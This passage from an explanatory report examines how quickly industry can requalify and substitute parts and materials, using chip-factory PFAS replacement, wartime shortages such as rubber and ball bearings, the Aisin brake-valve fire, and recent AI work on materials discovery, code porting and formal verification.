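2. Test it together with the other steps of the process (one to three months).
3. Use it for a fraction of normal production and compare the results (two to four months).
4. Update the documents and replace the old stock (two to three months).

This adds up to six to 13 months, or as many as 16 if the factory has to repeat the trial production. The consortium's members make chips and supply chip factories, and they published these figures while Europe was considering restrictions on PFAS, so they had a reason not to make replacement look easy. But factories do have reason to be cautious, because modern chips can have 70 or more printed layers, and one rinse liquid may touch all of them. If a new rinse ruined 0.1% of the chips at each of 70 layers, the factory would lose nearly 7% of its output.

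The consortium also describes a failed substitute, a new surfactant that one factory tried in the coloured coatings of camera sensors. After the liquid had been on the machine for a few weeks, the coatings came out too thick or too thin because the surfactant had changed how the liquid aged. By then testing had taken about nine months, and the supplier had to start again with a new formula. Although chemistry determined how fast the liquid aged, the supplier would probably have found the fault months earlier if it had left a bottle standing at room temperature from the first day.

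Replacing many materials takes longer because the work requires the same machines and engineers. The consortium expects a factory with 30 materials to replace to need five to eight years. Replacing them one at a time, at six to 13 months each, would take 15 to 32 years, so the consortium is already assuming that the factory works on three or four at once. Adding machines would help up to a point, but if a factory changes two materials at once and output falls, it can't easily tell which change caused the drop. Engineers can find out by testing the changes separately and together on different wafers, but the number of combinations doubles with each added change.

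Making the samples is also slow. *The Impact of a Potential PFAS Restriction on the Semiconductor Sector* (Tyrwhitt Jones, 2023), which the same consortium commissioned, reports that leading chips go through more than 2,000 steps and take about 26 weeks to make and test. It estimates that introducing a known alternative takes three to four years in total, even when the alternative works well and needs no new equipment. For changes to the packaging around a chip, customers have to start their own requalification at least one to two years ahead, and in some cases six or more.

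Intel limited changes between factories with a policy called "Copy Exactly". An Intel executive recalls in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024) that its factories had the same equipment, recipes and air conditioning, and even the same paint and tiles. The company had found that when engineers improved a process while moving it to a new factory, the share of working chips fell and took months to recover. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, concluded that "uncontrolled engineering innovation can limit output".

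Even minor changes had to pass several reviews. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998) describes a proposal to let wafers wait in a rack inside a furnace so that the next batch could start sooner. One reviewer asked whether the wafers would collect more dust there, so the engineers ran an experiment and found no significant difference. A colleague then asked whether the heat would grow a layer of oxide on the wafers, and another experiment showed that it didn't. Larger changes also needed a trial in normal production, which usually lasted about 30 days.

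Copy Exactly makes local redesign difficult, but it also lets one set of tests serve every factory. A planner with 100 identical factories could test and approve a substitute in one and then introduce it in all of them, though any fault the tests missed would also spread to all of them.

### Where the time goes

Requalification time has five parts, and nature fixes only some of them.

| Part | Fixed by nature | Fixed by institutions or caution |
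|---|---|---|
| Design | Very little | Too few engineers, secrecy between firms |
| Making samples | Time in furnaces and other machines | Waiting between machines, low priority |
| Physical tests | How fast the part wears or ages | Required hours, sample sizes and safety margins |
| Queues | Nothing, once there is enough equipment | Too few test chambers and spare production lines |
| Paperwork and legal approval | Nothing | All of it |

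Test equipment can matter as much as test conditions. TopLine's *Qual Flow Chart for AEC-Q101* (2011) allows 102 days for 1,000 temperature cycles. At two cycles an hour, a typical rate for small components, those cycles would take about three weeks. The same chart allows six days for a 96-hour life test, so handling and measurement add two days to a four-day test.

ZVEI's schedule for a change that affects only the chip allows 12 weeks, eight of them for replies and closing the case. If this paperwork were done immediately, the process would take four weeks. A change that also affects the circuit board would take 12 weeks instead of 20.

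A new version of a leading chip would take longer. Making and testing the samples takes 26 weeks, the 1,000-hour life test takes six, and the simplest customer approval takes 12, for a total of 44 weeks. Suppose half of the 26 weeks is waiting that a planner could eliminate, and approval takes only four weeks because customers answer immediately. The total would still be 23 weeks, or more than five months. Computer simulation could replace some tests if engineers trusted it enough.

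The requirements of the physical tests reflect both nature and human caution, and the two are hard to separate. A committee decided that 1,000 hours of testing was enough, although nature determines how much damage a chip suffers in that time. Space agencies and carmakers have made different choices about the same kinds of chip. According to another NASA comparison, spacecraft makers usually test every plastic-packaged chip they will use and also destroy a sample from the same lot. Under the automotive standard AEC-Q100, a chipmaker qualifies a product once and then relies on process control.

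### Two faults that appeared late

Longer tests are worth the wait only if they catch faults that would otherwise appear in use. The usual tests missed faults in both the welded cargo ships of the Second World War and Takata's airbags, but for different reasons.

American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945. They welded the hulls instead of riveting them, which saved a great deal of labour. Some of the ships cracked suddenly in cold water, and a few broke in two. A government inquiry in 1946 covered about 4,700 welded merchant ships, including other types, and found that nearly 1,000 had fractures and eight had been lost.

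The steel had met its specification, which covered strength and stretch at room temperature. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, showed that the steel turned brittle below a certain temperature. Riveted ships had used similar steel with less trouble, because a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate. Welding joined the plates into one continuous piece, so a crack could run across the whole ship. Many cracks started at the square corners of the hatches, where the stress was highest.

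Engineers could have predicted the danger from existing knowledge, though probably not how often it would occur. They had been breaking notched steel bars with a swinging hammer since around 1900 to see how brittle they were. Several new welded bridges in Belgium had cracked between 1938 and 1940, some in hard frost. Cooling a few bars of ship steel and breaking them would have taken an afternoon, but nobody required it because the old design hadn't needed it. A planner who had read the whole literature might well have ordered the test, and fast reasoning would have helped more here than a longer trial. Shipyards used simple remedies, rounding the hatch corners and adding riveted strips to stop cracks.

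The fault in Takata's airbags took years to develop. Around 2000, the Japanese company began to inflate airbags with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate, which was cheaper than the compound it had used before. Moisture got into the propellant, and daily temperature changes made its tablets swell and become porous. Porous tablets burn faster because they have more surface area. In a crash, some built up so much pressure that the inflator's metal case burst and sprayed fragments at the people in the car. The worst inflators became dangerous after about six to nine years in hot, humid places. The fault killed at least 28 people in the United States, where the recalls covered about 67 million inflators.

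Chemists already knew that ammonium nitrate absorbs water and that its crystals change shape and volume at about 32 °C. Takata added another salt to suppress that change. Former engineers at Autoliv, a competitor, told the New York Times that they had examined Takata's design in the late 1990s and considered it too dangerous to copy. So the type of fault was predictable, but it was much harder to predict how many years it would take to appear. That depended on the seals, the climate and the daily temperature cycle together, so a few weeks of testing in dry heat would have revealed little about it.

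Part of the failure came from dishonesty rather than ignorance. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data, so better physical tests would have helped only if someone had reported the results truthfully.

The recall also shows that a known fault can be manageable for a while. Factories couldn't make enough inflators of other designs, so carmakers replaced some old Takata inflators with new ones of the same type. The new inflators were safe for the first few years, but carmakers later had to replace them too.

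### Accepting more risk in robots and factories

The car and aircraft industries are cautious largely because a fault can kill people. A planner could reasonably accept more risk in a warehouse robot or a conveyor belt, where a failed part might lead only to a repair. Chip standards already allow for this: the JEDEC qualification standard that Designer's Guide reproduces refers to a separate method for fitting tests to a particular application.

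In a fast-growing economy, waiting to test a substitute part can reduce growth more than using a bad one. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year until one part runs out, and building more requires a substitute. If the planner waits a year for tests, after four years there will be eight times as many robots as when the part ran out. If it uses the substitute immediately and the part is sound, there will be 16 times as many. Now suppose the part is bad, so that every robot with it fails permanently after two years, and factories switch to a sound part as soon as the first robots fail. After four years, there will still be about 10.5 times as many working robots, more than if the planner had waited.

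If the test took only six months, waiting would leave 11.3 times as many robots. Using the substitute immediately would still give more robots on average unless the chance of such a fault was above about 85%.

The example favors taking the risk because it assumes that a bad part harms only the robot that contains it, and that a sound replacement is ready when the first robots fail. Either assumption could be wrong. A contaminated chemical can spoil a chip factory's output for weeks, and a cracked pressure vessel can destroy the plant around it. Robots that work near people would also need stricter tests. The wartime ships are an encouraging precedent, since fractures sank eight of about 4,700, while around 200 Liberty ships were lost during the war from all causes. But shipyards could repair a few thousand hulls far more easily than carmakers could trace tens of millions of airbags.

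Some faults would show up sooner in robots that work around the clock than in cars. A car is driven for 12,000 hours over 15 years or so, and such a robot would work that many hours in about 16 months. A planner could run a few hundred robots harder than the rest and stop using a part once it wore out in any of them, much as engineers keep a test airframe ahead of the fleet in simulated flights. This wouldn't reveal faults that depend on age rather than use, such as the one in Takata's airbags, whose propellant absorbed moisture even in parked cars.

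## Coordinated redesign in wars and supply emergencies

Replacing a part takes months partly because suppliers and customers wait for one another, which they can stop doing in an emergency. AI 2027 uses wartime production as an analogy, and many firms did work together to get around several wartime shortages. There is also at least one good case from peacetime. These cases are the closest thing to a test of what a superintelligent planner could gain from coordination alone.

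### Brake valves after the Aisin fire

On 1 February 1997, a fire in Kariya, Japan, destroyed almost all the production lines for a brake valve that helps prevent skidding. Toyota used the valve in nearly every vehicle, and Aisin Seiki, the only supplier, made 32,500 a day. Toyota had two or three days' stock, and new special-purpose machines could take months to arrive. In *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) used interviews at six of the companies involved to reconstruct what happened next.

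Aisin set up an emergency team while the lines were still burning, and the next day it began faxing drawings to other firms. Sixty-two firms, including a sewing-machine company that had never made a car part, agreed to make valves. Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, had a prototype on 3 February and started volume production the next day. Nearly all of Toyota's plants were idle on 4 and 5 February. By 10 February they were building 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, compared with a planned 15,500.

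The firms kept the valve's design but changed how it was made, using machining centres, which are computer-controlled tools that can be programmed to cut many different parts. This process needed far more labour and machine time than Aisin's. Denso, the largest supplier in the group, made at most 2,200 valves a day with about 40 machining centres. At that rate, replacing Aisin's whole output would have taken about 590 machining centres. Denso's costs of more than 300 million yen work out at roughly 4,000 yen or more per valve, compared with the normal cost of 770 to 1,400 yen for a finished valve.

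Requalification took hours. Denso delivered its prototype early on 5 February and began volume production that evening. Aisin could approve the valves quickly because the design was unchanged and its own staff checked every valve before it went to a carmaker. Such checks catch faults that a gauge can find, such as a hole that is slightly too wide, but would not have caught a fault that develops slowly, like the one in Takata's propellant.

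The valve was also an easy part to share. According to notes to *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, the version of the study published in MIT Sloan Management Review, it was a mature product whose technology was neither especially advanced nor proprietary. But Aisin made more than 100 main types, which slowed the recovery.

Toyota gave few direct orders. The supplier Taiho rejected five of six design changes that Aisin proposed because they didn't suit its machines, and a workshop with six employees made its own drills. A planner that imposed a single method could have lost some of this local knowledge. But Aisin couldn't keep up with questions, even after installing 250 extra telephones and handing out 300 mobile phones. A superintelligent planner could have answered every firm at once and written the programs for their machines. It would still have been short of drills, because Aisin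 had saved only enough from the fire to give each firm one.

### Silver in place of copper

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, got around a copper shortage by using stored silver. Its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets. Their windings needed so much copper that the Army borrowed silver from the US Treasury instead, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The loan came to 14,700 tons, according to *Our Hidden Past* by the plant's successor, the Y-12 National Security Complex.

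Contractors cast the bullion into coils and busbars (thick conductors that carry current) between October 1942 and September 1944, according to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*. They started four months before construction of Y-12, so the change of metal probably delayed the project only slightly.

The engineering was simple. Silver conducts 6% better than copper, so a silver conductor needs about 6% less volume than a copper one (1/1.06 = 0.94). Silver is also 17% denser, so the conductor weighs about 10% more (0.94 × 1.17 = 1.10). The 14,700 tons of silver therefore replaced roughly 13,300 tons of copper.

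The government could wind Y-12's magnets with silver because it already owned the metal and a coil doesn't use it up. A private firm buying silver at the market price probably would not have done so. The Treasury, which lent the silver, got all but 67 tons back after the war, and Y-12 kept using the rest until 1970. But the loan was larger than a year's output from all the world's silver mines, so the whole electrical industry could not have made the same substitution.

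### Ball bearings after Schweinfurt

The Allies bombed Germany's ball-bearing factories because planners expected a shortage of this one part to limit production of aircraft, vehicles and machine tools. The German aviation industry alone used 2.4 million bearings a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*. The article puts Schweinfurt's share of German bearing output at nearly two-thirds. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), based on captured records and interrogations, puts it at about half.

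American bombers first hit Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, and the town's ball-bearing output in September was 35% of its earlier level. If factories elsewhere kept up their production, national output fell to about 68% of normal using the US Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate of the town's share, or 57% using the magazine's. A second raid in October also caused severe damage, and production did not fully recover until autumn 1944. Yet the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

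The government appointed a "czar" with unlimited priority for workers and materials. The bombs had damaged machine tools much less than buildings, so he had more to work with than aerial photographs suggested. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing wherever they could. One old alternative is the plain bearing, in which a shaft turns on a film of oil instead of on balls. Manufacturers also drew on large stocks.

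The Survey doesn't separate the effect of redesign from that of the stocks, and later historians emphasise the slack in Germany's supply. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025), drawing on a 1962 analysis by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that Germany had more than enough bearings before the raids, so it could concentrate the remaining supply on the most important weapons. Imports probably mattered less. An anonymous contributor to the forum thread *Daylight strategic bombing German ball bearings*, citing two unnamed papers, says that Sweden supplied about 10% of German needs through 1943.

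Three facts make the German success look smaller. The attackers lost 62 of 228 bombers in the October raid and stayed away from Schweinfurt for four months, which gave the Germans time to make repairs. Harrison and Voth report that German industry moved 4,100 factories out of danger in the year to November 1944, using more than 70% of the available construction materials. The official production index, which showed impressive growth, also did not reflect a decline in the quality of weapons.

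### Synthetic rubber

The United States faced a more difficult shortage in 1942. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off 97% of the American supply of natural rubber, according to *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025). In April the country had about 634,000 long tons in stock (a long ton is slightly more than a tonne), which was less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

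Chemists already knew how to make a replacement for natural rubber. German companies produced a synthetic rubber called Buna S, and *Synthetic Rubbers* (Wood, 1940) reviewed the properties and uses of several types well before Pearl Harbor. Factories make Buna S by combining three parts butadiene, a gas, with one part styrene. American companies already sold styrene, but almost nobody made butadiene, so the country needed a new industry to supply it.

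The government paid about $700 million for 51 plants. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes how companies and universities shared patents. NIST, the federal standards laboratory, helped standardise the tests so that different plants made the same product. The output figures come from the Polymer Science Learning Center. Field gives total consumption, including natural rubber.

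| Year | Buna S made (tons) | All rubber used (long tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | – | 781,000 |
| 1942 | 3,721 | 394,000 |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 489,000 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 711,000 |

This was a great achievement, but it took about two years, and for much of that time the country coped mainly by using less rubber. President Roosevelt rationed petrol, which was plentiful in most of the country, to stop people from wearing out their tyres. A national speed limit of 35 miles per hour served the same purpose.

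Poor planning caused part of the delay. In November 1940, officials had a proposal to make 100,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year, and they expected the plants to take 18 months to build. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's industrial lending, thought the plants were a waste of money and cancelled the programme in February 1941. He later approved a smaller one, but nobody had started building a butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. If construction had begun in November 1940, the first plants could have been ready around May 1942, just after the imports stopped.

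Planners also chose the slower technology. They designed the programme around making butadiene from petroleum, as Standard Oil of New Jersey had proposed, although plants could also make it from alcohol. The alcohol plants were simpler, and the government could order whisky distilleries to supply the alcohol. Three of these plants made about 76% of the butadiene produced up to June 1944. By comparing the two routes, a planner with no commercial interest in either could have saved many months without any new science.

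In September 1942 the president's advisers Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, recommended a single administrator with full authority and "no further substitutions in the plans now laid down". They hoped that output of the two main synthetic rubbers would total 425,000 tons by the end of 1943, but warned that delays of as little as 120 days could cut it by more than half. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* describes a similar policy of "no-more-changes-in-technology". A planner that can produce a better design overnight still has to consider the valves and boilers that factories have already made for the old one.

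Then natural rubber became the bottleneck again. Synthetic rubber heats up more than natural rubber when it flexes, so manufacturers had to blend the two for most products, and aircraft and heavy truck tyres could contain no synthetic rubber. By late 1944 the natural stock was below 100,000 tons while synthetic rubber piled up unused. The blends also took longer to mill, and from January to August 1944 a shortage of milling capacity limited the output of finished goods. A lack of carbon black, which strengthens tyres, held back production in early 1945.

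Field argues that the rubber shortage probably made an invasion of France in 1943 impossible, but the wartime director of rubber programmes said in 1945 that the shortage had delayed no military operation. Field estimates that stockpiling enough natural rubber before the war to replace all the synthetic output would have cost about $780 million. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost about $2.2 billion.

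### German aviation fuel in 1944

Germany failed to replace its aviation fuel, although it used the methods that had worked for ball bearings. Almost all of this fuel came from 13 synthetic fuel plants, which Allied bombers began attacking in May 1944. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, monthly output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

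The government appointed another czar, Edmund Geilenberg, with the same overriding priority and as many as 350,000 workers. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first attack, and in July it restarted within two or three days of each of two more raids. But the bombers returned each time, and Leuna averaged 9% of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

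A ball-bearing factory could move its machines into many small workshops, but engineers could not easily divide a synthetic fuel plant, which was a single connected system of pipes and pressure vessels. Fuel stocks ran out in about six months. The air force cut the time for running in new engines from two hours to half an hour and gave pilots less training. These measures saved fuel but replaced none of it, and poorly trained pilots crashed more often.

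Jet aircraft offered a way around the fuel shortage because their engines could burn a cruder fuel, closer to diesel. But Germany was also short of the nickel and chromium that make steel resist heat. Its engineers designed the Jumo 004 jet engine to use very little of either, and many of them lasted only 10 to 25 hours. Germany had built 1,400 jets by May 1945, too late to matter. The Survey blames part of the delay on Hitler's order to turn the main jet fighter into a bomber.

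The fuel plants had also supplied hydrogen, nitrogen and methanol to other industries. Nitrogen output fell by almost three-quarters, and munitions makers filled shells partly with rock salt. Synthetic rubber production dropped to a sixth of its peak.

This failure is an imperfect guide to peacetime because the bombing never stopped. If the Allies had kept bombing Schweinfurt in late 1943, the two cases might look more alike. Natural rubber in aircraft tyres is a clearer example of a failed substitution. Nobody bombed American laboratories, and the programme had money and high priority, but chemists found no replacement before the war ended.

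### What coordination supplied

The speed of recovery depended largely on how much people had to build.

| Shortage | Already available | Still to make | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake valves | Drawings, machining centres | Drills, fixtures, programs | About 10 days to near-normal car output |
| Copper for magnets | Idle Treasury silver | Coils and busbars | Ready during construction |
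| Ball bearings | Stocks, surviving machines | Repaired and relocated factories | About a year to regain output |
| Natural rubber | Known chemistry, distilleries | 51 plants | About two years, with natural rubber still scarce |
| Aviation fuel | Known process, small stocks | The same plants, repeatedly | Never |

All of the successful workarounds started from known designs, and none needed a scientific discovery during the emergency. The quickest used equipment or materials that already existed for another purpose. People also accepted drawbacks they would have refused in normal times, such as expensive valves or slow driving. At Aisin, they relaxed the paperwork and cost targets but kept the safety checks.

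Markets would have struggled to supply some of what these efforts needed. Firms don't normally give rivals their drawings, and they lose days if they negotiate a price first. Denso and Kayaba, another supplier, started making valves without an agreement on payment, and Aisin later covered their costs. The incentives were partly commercial, since every supplier wanted Toyota's plants to reopen and hoped for future orders. The rubber programme had a guaranteed buyer. Private investors would have wanted one before building plants that cheap natural rubber could bankrupt after the war.

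Governments could also decide which projects came first. American agencies allotted steel, copper and aluminium to projects according to their importance, and could issue instructions that overrode a factory's other orders, as the Manhattan District History's *General Priorities Program* explains. But putting one project first delays others. The rubber plants needed the same heat exchangers, pumps and stainless steel as the plants for aviation fuel, and the officials in charge of the two programmes fought over them.

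In an industrial explosion, many inputs would be scarce at once. A planner could rank the competing uses of those inputs far better than wartime officials did, but ranking them would not increase the supply of a material such as stainless steel. There would also be little idle capacity. Toyota's suppliers could spare hundreds of machining centres for a few weeks because other production could be delayed, whereas a well-planned economy growing as fast as possible would already be using them. To have spare capacity in an emergency, the planner would have to keep some machines and stocks in reserve, which would slow growth in normal times.

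### Workarounds that people forget

Historians and business schools study the Aisin fire because the recovery was so fast. Famous workarounds are weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed, and failed attempts usually leave fewer records. Even within a successful programme, people tend to remember the part that worked.

In their search for rubber, American officials expected 60,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1943 and 120,000 in 1944, but got only 26,200 and 32,800. In March 1942 Congress provided $45 million for a programme to produce rubber from guayule, a desert shrub. The plants take four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of them under before they yielded much. Field objects to the popular story of a synthetic rubber "miracle" partly because it leaves out these alternatives and the larger stockpile that would have made the miracle unnecessary.

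Starting from a list made before the outcomes were known can reduce this bias. In 1940 the Army and Navy Munitions Board classified 14 materials as strategic, including rubber, silk, quinine, quartz crystals, tin and tungsten. Nylon soon replaced silk in parachutes, and the synthetic drug atabrine replaced much of the quinine used against malaria. Chemists had developed both before the United States entered the war. But makers of military radios still needed natural quartz from Brazil, because factories did not grow good crystals commercially until the 1950s. For metals such as tungsten, the country relied heavily on finding more supply as well as using less.

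Toyota's record is also mixed. It still had its supplier network when the 2011 earthquake damaged a chip factory owned by Renesas, a major supplier of microcontrollers to carmakers, but the machining centres that had helped Toyota recover in 1997 could not make microcontrollers. Carmakers sent large teams to help repair the factory, which still took nearly three months to resume even limited production.

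## Which steps of redesign AI can shorten

Toyota's suppliers could copy the brake valve within days because Aisin had already designed it. In most shortages, somebody first has to find a substitute, design it into the product and write any software it needs. The redesign then requires samples, tests, approval and new factory tools. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 already did much of the software work and some of the rest. Although they were not superintelligent planners, their results give an early idea of which steps AI could shorten.

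### Finding and designing a candidate

Engineers replace a standard part, such as one of Nexperia's diodes, mostly by comparing data sheets, which AI can do in minutes. Replacing a material is harder, because the best candidate may be one that nobody has made.

Researchers usually start with density functional theory, a method that calculates a crystal's energy from the positions of its atoms. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. The calculations are slow, so AI models estimate the answers and pick out the candidates that deserve a full calculation. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted so many stable crystals this way that *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) compares the gain to roughly 800 years of manual discovery. That comparison is based on predictions, and the chemists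 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were new, credible and useful at the same time, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

Magnets without rare earths are an obvious target for this kind of search. *Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy* (2025) reports nine new stable compounds of iron, cobalt and zirconium, and 81 that are nearly stable. The researchers then adjusted one of the compounds on the computer to make its magnetism harder to turn. They calculated that turning the magnetism away from its preferred direction would take 1.1 megajoules per cubic metre, compared with almost 5 for the neodymium compound, so the new compound's magnetism would resist heat and opposing fields much less. Ames National Laboratory's AI search for such magnets was also at the discovery stage in June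 2026, judging by AZoM's *Securing America’s Critical Mineral Supply Through Physics-Informed AI* (2026).

A longer list of candidate materials is only useful if people can sort it. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) notes that most of the candidates its researchers looked at were unrealistic variants of well-known compounds. Winn (2026) explains in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* that MIT researchers have added a component to design models that favours stable, practical materials, which could save laboratories some of the money and time they spend on screening.

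There is less evidence on the design of whole products. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced manufacturing, cites one case in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*. A Chinese company wanted a robotic arm to move chess pieces, but the arm it had would have raised the price to around $40,000. The company said that using AI for engineering work brought the cost down to $1,000. This is the company's own account, it concerns a toy, and it doesn't give the time saved. The case is consistent with the idea that many designs are expensive because nobody has put enough engineering hours into them.

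### Porting and proving software

Software offers much better evidence, because programmers can measure both the time and the result. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives the size as 535,496 lines and the time as 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

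The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating each common pattern.
2. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once.
4. Claude fixed the errors that stopped the program from compiling, meaning turning into something a computer can run.
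5. It then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

The tests were crucial. They make more than a million checks, and they didn't need translating because they were written in a third language. They missed 19 faults, all of which Sumner's team later fixed. One fault came from a line that looked like only a check but also did something the program needed. Rust removes such checks from the finished program, so the fault appeared only in the version customers would get, not in the one programmers use for testing. In July, eight weeks after accepting the new code, the team was still running security reviews and automated tests. Claude Code was already using the new code by then, but the first full release of Bun in Rust had not yet come out.

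Tesla's engineers took weeks to write firmware for substitute chips in 2021. An AI system that can translate Bun's half a million lines of code in 11 days could presumably rewrite the drivers for one microcontroller in hours, if it had the source code. But Bun's tests run on ordinary computers, while a controller's program has to work with sensors, motors and a particular chip.

In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 598 small firmware tasks for several common microcontrollers. When the models could see only whether their code compiled, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed when run. On the worst combination of chip and programming framework (the ready-made code that firmware builds on), 73% failed.

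In one task, the program had to switch a sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light. The model set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never measured ultraviolet and kept reporting zero. Zero is a normal reading indoors, so the model treated the program as working. It found the mistake only when it could shine simulated ultraviolet light on a simulated sensor and the reading stayed at zero.

Zhao and colleagues built a simulator that lets the models do this, with virtual chips, sensors, circuits and radio links. Using it raised the overall success rate from about 80% to 89.1%. Reading only the program's printed output helped very little, because the models misread it and broke nearly as many working programs as they fixed.

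The simulator's results matched those from real circuit boards for 98.3% of the programs the researchers checked. That is accurate enough to find most mistakes without a laboratory, but not to replace laboratory testing. If the same rate applied independently to each of Tesla's 19 controller variants, the simulator would be right about all of them only 72% of the time (0.983¹⁹). It is particularly weak on exact timing, because two of the three chip emulators that Zhao and colleagues used carry out the right instructions but don't reproduce how long each takes on the real chip. A motor controller that misses its 100-microsecond deadline only when several urgent jobs coincide could therefore pass the simulated test.

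AI systems can also work directly with hardware. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) connected six models to radio equipment and measuring instruments, which raised the share of wireless tasks they completed from 54% to 79%. Their success rate on the hardest task rose from 17% to 83%. These tests run in real time, but debugging a radio link takes minutes or hours, far less time than ageing a chip.

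### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, including those that tests never try. Even an eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, too many to test one by one. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude wrote such proofs for programs built from 123 open-source libraries. Comparable projects had taken experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that this one took a few weeks.

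The proofs show that each of 239 test programs will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. A separate, much simpler program called a proof checker confirmed every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs don't show that the software does everything its users want, and they apply to a model of one type of processor running one task at a time.

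Firmware engineers could use the same method to rule out whole classes of fault on a substitute chip. For example, they could prove that no combination of sensor readings makes a brake controller overwrite its own memory. To prove that the controller always reacts in time, they would also need an accurate model of the new chip's timing. They would still have to test for physical faults, such as cracked solder joints, because a proof about the program can't rule them out.

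Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, with proofs now easier to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and describing the system correctly. Their company sells verification services, but the point is sound. If the specification lists the wrong sensor range, the proof will show only that the controller works in that wrong range. Sumner's team could take most of its specification from the old program, but a redesigned controller that does the work of two old ones has no equivalent program to take it from.

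### Making samples

Some laboratories use robots to mix, heat and measure materials, with AI choosing what to try. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) recount the dispute that followed in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. Other chemists reexamined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known materials whose atoms were less neatly arranged than predicted. In a correction, the A-Lab researchers reduced the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction system.

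The argument over whether the compounds were new hardly matters for manufacturing, because a factory that needs a substitute can use a compound that chemists described decades ago. The laboratory's speed matters more. It made about two of its targets a day, although it counted partly disordered versions as successes, and those may have different properties than the ordered ones.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then tested predictions themselves by trying to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and examined the results with X-rays. Only six formed a predicted structure, and some of those were already known. Three were new compounds, and another sample had a new structure that differed from the predicted one.

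| Result | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| A predicted structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same compound | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Other mixed solid | 1 |
| Separated into other materials | 11 |
| Not the predicted structure, otherwise unclear | 4 |

For the disordered samples, the calculation was accurate but misleading because it gave every element its own place in the crystal. In the real metal, similar atoms such as molybdenum and iridium shared places at random. A separate AI model that estimates disorder from the chemical formula would have helped. It had put the risk above 50% for nine of the ten disordered targets and at 20% or less for the three new compounds. But many targets with almost no predicted risk of disorder separated into other materials.

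Success also depends heavily on the type of material. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in one well-understood chemical family and another that made none of 15 sulphides and selenides.

Once a material has been chosen, somebody has to work out how to make it. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) compared instructions written by chemists with instructions written by AI models, and tested both in a laboratory. For known materials, 83% of the chemists' instructions and 75% of the models' worked. For unknown materials, 17% of the chemists' and 22% of the models' did. After both groups saw the results and tried again, the success rates for unknown materials were 22% for the chemists and 14% for the models. All these differences are within the margin of error. The models are therefore useful, because they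 did about as well as experienced people, but neither group was good at making unknown materials.

The best results come from materials that a laboratory can make and measure quickly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a set of robots that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals to improve their brightness and colour, then scaled up production 30-fold. Solid materials that need furnaces take longer. Di Gianluca and colleagues kept many samples at 1,000 °C for a week to let the atoms settle. Some useful lithium compounds also react with air, and *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an automated laboratory that protects them from it. Its researchers point out that AI can propose materials far faster than ordinary laboratories can evaluate them.

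News reports often use "new material" for anything from a calculation to a commercial product. The examples here have reached very different stages.

| Stage | What researchers or manufacturers have established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | The compound should be stable | Iron–cobalt–zirconium magnets |
| Synthesised | A sample has the right structure | ZrPt₅Si, one of the three new compounds |
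| Tested | Samples have the desired properties | Rainbow's nanocrystals |
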